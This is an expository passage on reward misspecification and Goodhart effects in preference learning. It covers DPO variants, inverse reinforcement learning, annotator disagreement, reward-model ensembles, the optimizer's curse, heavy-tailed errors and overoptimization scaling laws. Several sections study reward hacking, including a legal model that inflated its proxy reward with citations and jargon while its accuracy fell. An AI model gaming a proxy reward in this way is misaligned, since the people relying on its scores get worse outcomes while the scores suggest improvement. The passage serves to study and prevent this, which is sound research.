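To remedy this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. Unconstrained, these numbers could fit the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to values that would not change the policy if a developer added them to the reward in two-stage training, at least under weak optimization pressure.

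In the three-response example, this restriction means that responses 1 and 2 must receive the same δ, because θ can only trade one against the other. The true rewards then split exactly:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy accounts for the first part with θ = −0.5β, and the auxiliary numbers account for the second. At β = 0.5, this gives θ = −0.25 for any mix of comparisons that links all three responses. Two-stage training would give θ = −0.33, and the two values converge as the pressure falls.

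Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with two test sets, RewardBench v2 and a version of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro that pairs each correct answer with a wrong one. A model scores a point when it gives the better answer a higher probability. The table lists percentage changes in accuracy from the base model. "Own data" means they trained on 80% of the test set's examples and evaluated on the rest. "Other data" means they trained on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset.

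| Model | Test set | DPO, own data | AuxDPO, own data | DPO, other data | AuxDPO, other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench v2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench v2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
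| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench v2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons but lost once to IPO, another variant of DPO, which gained 14.6% with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on other data. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its answers to MMLU-Pro, it got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

These scores alone don't prove that misspecification was the cause, since thousands of extra free parameters could also help by fitting odd labels. Better evidence comes from runs in which the researchers trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, which shrinks the set of rewards the policy can express. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in those runs too. Neither method corrects for raters who reward the wrong thing.

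### Two-stage training compared with DPO

Two-stage training is also misspecified if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which kind of misspecification affects which method. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

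| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal; two-stage can be worse |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage finds the best policy in the class; DPO can be worse | Either can win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

DPO is unaffected by a weak reward model because it never fits one. With a weak policy, two-stage training does better than DPO because it learns the true reward first and then looks for the best policy available. Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs, does not always close the gap between them. But if the reward model and the policy are both wrong and can express the same rewards, online DPO can beat both two-stage training and standard DPO.

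In practice, the optimal policy is harder to represent than the reward. A reward model scores a finished reply, whereas a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To be optimal, the policy must encode at each token how much reward the rest of the reply is likely to receive, which depends on the base policy as well as on the reward. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

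They also compare how much data the methods need when neither model is misspecified. In a task with two-token replies, the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model that searches for the best k features has an error of order k log(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. But searching all sets of ten features is impractical. The practical alternative has an error bound of √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than DPO's minimum error at those sample sizes, so the proof does not show that it beats DPO there.

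Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last block of the reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. These results fit the theory, but the models are small and the researchers created the misspecification deliberately.

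### Wrong models of how people choose

So far the raters have followed the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a particular kind of noisy rationality. The corresponding assumption about actions is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person takes an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Inverse reinforcement learning uses assumptions like this to infer a person's reward from their actions.

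A wrong assumption about how a person makes decisions can do more harm than the person's irrationality itself. In simulations with random decision problems and a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because they never consider a large one further away. An observer who assumes that they planned ahead concludes that they don't want the large reward.

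In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of a person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

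Hong and colleagues' negative theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance ε > 0. In every such case, there is a possible person who behaves within ε of the model in every situation and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. Yet the reward inferred for this person has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

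Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c, for both the person and the assumed model. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the two over the situations the person encounters. The bound held in simulations with short-sighted and overconfident agents. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game Lunar Lander. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model moved from a near-optimal player towards the recorded behaviour.

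Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which wrong models of human behavior are harmless. If an observer assumes that people act optimally, no deviation is safe. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Ranking all policies correctly requires people to be Boltzmann-rational, and the observer can be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how random their choices are. A wrong temperature rescales the inferred reward, which matters under an exponential tilt because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

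In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors can get. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when both rewards rank all policies alike. They prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, two rewards can be almost 1 apart and still produce arbitrarily close policies. They also show that even a tiny mistake in the discount rate (the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay) or in the model of how actions change the environment can cause an error of at least 0.5.

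To see why the discount result holds, let Φ be any function of the situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. Adding K[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the reward does not change the behaviour of a person with discount rate γ, because the added terms cancel over time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 therefore can't rule out such a term in the person's reward. If the person's actual rate is 0.99, the terms no longer cancel and leave −0.01KΦ(s′), which outweighs the real reward when K is large enough.

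Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier positive result for using squared distance, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but recommend opposite behaviour. They also object that the theorem assumes only one reward fits the data best, and that its concavity condition is hard to check. However, their own theorems describe worst cases over all possible rewards, and they acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove some of the bad cases. Hong and colleagues did restrict the rewards in their experiments, to one unknown number per task, such as the position of the landing pad. This excludes a hidden Φ, so their encouraging results may not extend to rewards with many parameters. Comparisons between single chatbot replies avoid the discount problem because they involve no sequence of steps, but it could arise when developers infer rewards from how people carry out long tasks.

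### Annotators who differ for unrecorded reasons

A Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong because it pools people with different preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each reply any score, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another reply.

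Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70% and gets the higher score, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. In an example from the paper, a college-admissions assistant asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units from this information, while the rest lose 1 unit because it distracts them. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of raters prefer a reply without the information, so the fitted reward for mentioning the grants, relative to leaving them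 out, is ln(20/80), or about −1.4.

Under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank replies by average value if the unrecorded differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking raters for numerical values would solve the problem in principle, since least-squares regression converges to the average. But it would also give raters with extreme preferences more influence, which the researchers note could be dangerous.

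Their method fits a distribution of scores to each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the labels reflect helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between replies accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with the mixture, so the method detected the conflict. A standard reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With one version of the method, ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, a pessimistic estimate, cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

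### Disagreement among reward models

The spread of those distributions comes from disagreement among raters, and more data would not remove it. Developers also train ensembles of several reward models and treat disagreement between the models as a warning, but this measures a different kind of uncertainty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for the true objective and supplied the labels. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels. They then optimised against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for the variance. When they generated up to 12,500 replies per prompt and kept the one with the best score, the true score did not decline under either objective, but it did decline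 under the plain average when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, both objectives needed only a small KL penalty to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large and performed worse.

This test was favourable because the labels contained random mistakes but no systematic bias. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some errors remained because every member made them.

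In an ensemble of reward models, member i's score for a reply can be written as r + b + eᵢ, where r is the true value, b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own error, with variance σ². If the members' own errors are independent, the average of k scores has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/k. Disagreement between members can be used to estimate σ² but gives no information about b. If the members have the same misspecified form and learn from the same source, they will converge towards the same pseudo-true scores as the data grows, so their disagreement can vanish while b remains.

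The straight-line model of reply length shows how large the difference can be. Suppose five teams each fit a line to their own sample of 100 short replies. Their predictions for a 1,000-word reply will typically differ by a few tenths around an average of 30, but the true value is −60. Taking the lowest prediction gives about 29.8. If the teams used least squares on the same sample, they would get identical lines even with different random seeds.

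Adding a model with a different assumption can expose the problem. A quadratic curve, for example, would predict −60. But if the raters all prefer reassuring replies that solve nothing, every model that learns their preferences well will share the error, whatever its form.

Recent work has mostly improved how researchers compute uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less compute, including ones whose members share most of a network, and notes that individual reward models can still inherit systematic biases. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives each score upper and lower confidence bounds and attributes the uncertainty to the finite training set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a conformal method, which sets interval widths by checking the intervals against held-out data, and feeds the resulting uncertainty into policy training. If the held-out data come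 from the same raters, the intervals can be accurate about the raters' preferences and still miss the true objective.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives further reasons for caution about ensembles. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using ensemble disagreement to choose which replies to label worked no better than choosing at random. Low correlation between pairs of models is also weak reassurance, since Chen showed in 2026 that it does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges each fail on half of all replies, with every pair failing independently. The three never fail together if the number of failures on each reply is always even, but they all fail on a quarter of replies if it is always odd. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases. An optimiser searching for high scores is likely to find the replies on which all the judges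 fail, so the paper argues that a useful guarantee must concern the reply that the ensemble selects.

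## What happens when the highest estimate is chosen

Suppose the company's judge makes errors that average to zero. If the assistant writes many replies to a ticket and sends the one with the highest score, that score will still be too high on average, because replies that the judge overrates are more likely to come first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showing that unbiased estimates become biased upwards once someone selects the largest. Regression to the mean is the corresponding fact that a reply chosen for its extreme score has, on average, a less extreme true value.

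### The optimizer's curse

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

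The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure, which they traced to a fault in their simulation.

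Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Let e be the estimates and v the true values, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let j be the option that is truly best. Then

e(i) − v(i) ≥ e(i) − v(j) ≥ e(j) − v(j).

The first inequality holds because v(j) is the largest true value, and the second because e(i) is the largest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the choice of j does not depend on the estimates.

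### How much of the score is real

Let V be the true value of a reply and U = V + X the judge's score, where V and the error X are independent and normal, V has mean μ and X has mean zero. Define

s = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

The covariance of V − sU with U is Var(V) − s[Var(V) + Var(X)], which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − sU has the same mean, (1 − s)μ, whatever the score is. Therefore

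E[V | U = u] = μ + s(u − μ).

With equal variances, s = ½, so the true value is on average half as far above the mean as the score. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n replies and sends the highest-scoring one, for μ = 0 and variances of 1.

| Candidates n | KL from base policy | Mean score of the winner | Mean true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
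| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 4.58, and the true value of the reply with that score averages 2.29. The company gets half of what it expected, on average. Choosing the highest score is still the best it can do from the scores alone, and far better than choosing a random reply, which is worth zero on average.

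The KL column comes from a formula. Let F(u) be the share of the base policy's replies that score below u. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a reply with score u by nF(u)ⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new policy, ln n + (n − 1)E[ln F]. For the winner, ln F averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

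The exponential tilt is slightly more efficient. At pressure β, it shifts the mean score to 2β and the mean true value to β, with a KL divergence of β². The mean true value therefore grows as √KL, and a KL divergence of 5.91 gives a mean true value of 2.43 instead of 2.29.

### Shrinkage and the knowledge it needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy data and combine it with a prior. For normal variables, this means replacing the estimate u with μ + s(u − μ), where μ is the prior mean, a correction called shrinkage. If the prior and the noise variance are right, the average disappointment is zero. This is because the choice depends only on the estimates, so an expectation that already takes all of them into account remains correct after the choice.

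If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage moves them all toward the prior mean by the same factor, so the same option still ranks highest. Shrinkage still corrects the forecast, which matters if the company is deciding whether to act at all. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option ranks highest. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth 10, estimated with a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20, estimated with a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, and is typically 96. Using a prior with the right overall mean of −5 and standard deviation of 15, shrinkage lowers that 96 to about −3, but lowers a good action's estimate of 12 only to 11.7.

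Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate a prior's mean and spread from the options themselves. But the company can estimate only the total variance of U from the scores alone. To find s, it also needs to know how much of that variance is error.

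The company could score each reply with two judges. If their errors were independent, the covariance between the two scores would equal the variance of V, which is 1. If half of the error variance is common to both judges, the covariance is 1.5, so the company uses s = 0.75 and predicts a true value of 3.44 for the best of 1,000 replies, but it will get 2.29. Arbital objects that a wide search makes such mistakes worse because it tends to find the options for which the prior or the assumed noise variance is most wrong.

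### Light and heavy tails

All of this assumed normal errors, whose large values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. Power laws, where this probability is proportional to t^(−k), are heavy-tailed.

Suppose V is still standard normal, but the error follows a power law with k = 3. A reply with true value v scores above u if its error exceeds u − v. The probability of this is proportional to (u − v)^(−3), or roughly u^(−3)(1 + 3v/u) when u is large. Nearly every very high score comes from a very large error, so selection favours good replies only slightly. The average true value above the threshold is about 3/u, which is 0.3 for a threshold of 10. Under the normal model, a score of 10 predicted a true value of 5.

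El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases, assuming at first that the error is independent of the goal. In one, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the threshold u passes 1, raising it multiplies every candidate's chance of qualifying by the same factor, so the average goal among those that qualify stays the same. If the average error is 0.1, that average is 0.90.

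With a power-law error, the average goal among candidates scoring above a threshold u rises and then falls as u increases. For k = 2.5, with the power law holding from 0.1 upwards, the average goal is 0.50 with no selection, 0.88 among candidates scoring above 1.1, 0.64 among those above 2, and 0.52 among those above 10. Among the top scorers, the score and the goal are also negatively correlated. A candidate with goal g needs an error of at least u − g to score above u, and power-law errors above that minimum exceed it by an average amount proportional to it. Candidates with the lowest goal need the largest errors, so those that do score above u tend to get the highest scores.

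El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this for thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and best-of-1,000 sampling is narrower still, since it selects the top 0.1%.

If the error is independent of the goal, optimisation may not raise the average goal value, but it can't lower it. This holds for any error distribution, because a better reply is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. The exponential tilt gives a stronger result. Its weight, exp(β(V + X)), is the product of exp(βV) and exp(βX), so it reweights the goal V and the error X separately. The average goal value therefore rises with β as long as exp(βX) has a finite average under the base policy.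 That average is infinite for heavy-tailed errors.

When the error depends on the value of the goal, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where that value is lower. Selecting for high values of the measure then drives the average value of the goal towards minus infinity.

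Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a > b, the average goal among candidates whose measure exceeds a high threshold m grows like m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They call this benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure among those candidates goes to zero. In their other example, the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the worst candidates have the largest errors. The average goal then shrinks like 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means the error has a lighter tail. At m = 10 it is about 0.01 for k = 3 and 0.001 for k = 4. The lighter tail does more damage here, so a rule based only on tail thickness can mislead.

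### Why a KL penalty fails under heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty cannot guard against a misspecified reward if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed.

Let q(t) be the probability that the base policy writes a reply with error above t. Build a new policy that behaves like the base with probability 1 − p, and with probability p draws one of the base policy's replies with error above t. The KL divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its parts' divergences. The first part costs nothing and the second costs ln(1/q(t)), so

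KL ≤ p ln(1/q(t)).

If the error is independent of the true value, the average score rises by at least p times the difference between t and the average error. With q(t) = t^(−k) and p = t^(−1/2), the score rises by at least about √t, while the KL divergence is at most k ln t / √t, which goes to zero as t grows. The table uses k = 3.

| Error threshold t | Share of replies moved | Rise in mean score | KL at most |
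| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.04 |

The ratio of penalty to gain is roughly ln(1/q(t))/t. For a power law, this ratio falls toward zero as t grows, so larger errors incur less penalty per unit of gain. For exponential tails it stays constant, and for normal tails it grows like t/2, which is why a penalty works there.

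When the error is heavy-tailed, a penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the weight of the KL penalty, because some policies have an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has nearly the same average true value as the base. So by "catastrophic" they mean that a huge score brings no improvement. They add that training may not find these policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a stronger penalty, based on Rényi divergence, restores a finite limit on the score.

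Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked normally distributed. The other's looked normal for 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot but were ambiguous for random ones. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (natural-log units) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests covered small models and could have missed rarer extremes. A reward over finitely many texts is bounded, so strictly it can't have a heavy tail. In practice, the question is whether its largest errors are large enough to have the same effect.

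### Measured curves

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers held back 10,000 of them for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score for the policy.

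The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and constants a and b that they fitted separately for each method, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted a later run with 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping earlier.

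Independent normal noise accounts for part of this. It predicts a gold score proportional to d and a proxy score with a steeper slope, which matches the term in a. It can't produce the fall in the gold score, since E[V | U = u] increases with u at every score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is one of four types of Goodhart effect in a standard classification. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true value. I think these explanations are compatible, because both fit the straight-line model of reply length, which failed on long replies, where its error was large and the true value was low.

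If the error depends on the true value, the average true value can fall as the threshold rises, even when errors are unbiased and light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 if V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The average true value is 0.74 among replies scoring above 1 but only 0.32 among those scoring above 4. The judge scores excellent replies accurately, but mediocre ones are so much more common and so erratically scored that they outnumber the excellent ones among high scorers. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually climbs toward 1, rather than going to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the mediocre replies need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

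*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It finds that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. This fits the measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%. The theoretical version treats rewards as independent normal draws and bounds the gain by

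σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because the comparisons say nothing about replies outside the dataset, so at best a policy can find the best of the 2pM relevant replies inside it. With M = 300,000 and p = 1/1,000, a budget beyond 6.4 nats is useless. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only 17%. This bound levels off without falling, because it describes the best possible use of the data. A policy that keeps optimising a flawed proxy can still get worse.

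Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for DPO and related methods at high KL. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts this. If developers split the distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the gold score rises by bd ln k, provided a and b stay the same.

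The true objective can also start falling almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test set of 320 questions, training reduced accuracy by 43 percentage points overall, while answers included more citations and legal jargon and grew by 86 words on average.

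The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, but this is probably an average per token, which can add up to a large divergence over a long answer. If it were the divergence between whole answers, the expected accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 percentage points between the two checkpoints. The low value therefore doesn't prove that a small KL budget gives no protection. KL budgets from different papers are comparable only if they use the same unit.

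### A fall without noise

A fixed reward with no measurement error can produce the same curve. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a base policy writes two outputs 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy ranks the first above the second, so it looks informative on typical outputs, but it ranks the third highest. Under unlimited optimization pressure, the average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

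*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A policy's average total reward is a linear function of its coordinates, so every reward corresponds to a direction, and optimising means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

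Suppose a support team divides its effort between diagnosis, x, and friendly wording, y, with x + y at most 1. The true value is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, so their gradients are 37° apart. If the team starts from no effort and follows the proxy's steepest path, it reaches x = 1/3, y = 2/3, where the true value has risen from 0 to 1.33. All the effort is now in use, so the team can raise the proxy further only by moving effort from diagnosis to wording. The path ends at x = 0, y = 1, where the proxy reaches its maximum of 2 and the true value has dropped to 1.

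Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for early stopping. Suppose the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, it may make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward, which can therefore fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This happens when cos φ < sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy vector, so the rule is to stop when

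gain in proxy per unit distance < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

In the example, the threshold is 0.6 × √5 ≈ 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the team stops at the corner, before the true value falls. If the team had wrongly assumed that θ was 10°, the threshold would have been 0.39 and the team would have continued past the corner.

The rule protects against every true reward within the angle, so it also stops early when the true reward would have kept rising. If the true value were x + 3y, for example, stopping at the corner would give 2.33 instead of 3. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented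 every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Applying the rule to a chatbot would require a bound on θ. For single replies, the coordinates are the replies' probabilities, and cos θ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over all possible replies, with each reply counted equally. A company can usually measure this correlation only on replies its assistant already writes.

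## Surrogate endpoints and why correlation does not make one valid

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These arrhythmias are associated with cardiac death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), tested this in 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 received one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean follow-up of ten months, because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmic death, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as likely.

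Flecainide slows the spread of electrical signals through the heart, and in tissue that is short of blood this can let a signal circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Karakasis and colleagues think doctors have since applied the trial's result too broadly. Nearly four-fifths of the patients entered within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had an ejection fraction (a measure of pumping strength) above 50%. The trial is therefore weak evidence about stable patients with other heart conditions. For the patients it did study, suppression of extra beats was a badly misleading surrogate endpoint.

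### Prentice's criteria

Early definitions of a surrogate endpoint asked for little more than a good correlation with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. A valid test of whether treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether treatment affects the true endpoint. If treatment T, surrogate S and outcome Y are each measured once, his two operational criteria are

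P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

The first means once we know a patient's surrogate value, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The second means the surrogate helps predict the outcome. Prentice's own version uses death rates over time and the surrogate's whole history up to each moment.

Under the first criterion,

P(Y = 1 | T) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s) P(S = s | T),

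where the sum runs over the surrogate's values. Treatment appears on the right only through the distribution of S, so a treatment that leaves S alone also leaves Y alone. For the converse, Prentice has to rule out changes in S whose effects on average risk cancel exactly. If S takes only the values 0 and 1, the formula becomes

effect on Y = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × effect on S.

In the example with two replies, the support assistant's judge meets both of Prentice's criteria. The score shows which reply was given, and each reply solves the same share of problems whichever version of the assistant wrote it. Switching from the careful reply to the reassuring one changes the solve rate by −0.5, so the score's rise of 0.35 at β = 2 implies a drop of about 18 percentage points in problems solved. A company that knew the −0.5 figure could calculate this drop from the judge's scores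 alone. A surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria can therefore be used to detect an effect, but a higher surrogate value doesn't have to mean a better outcome.

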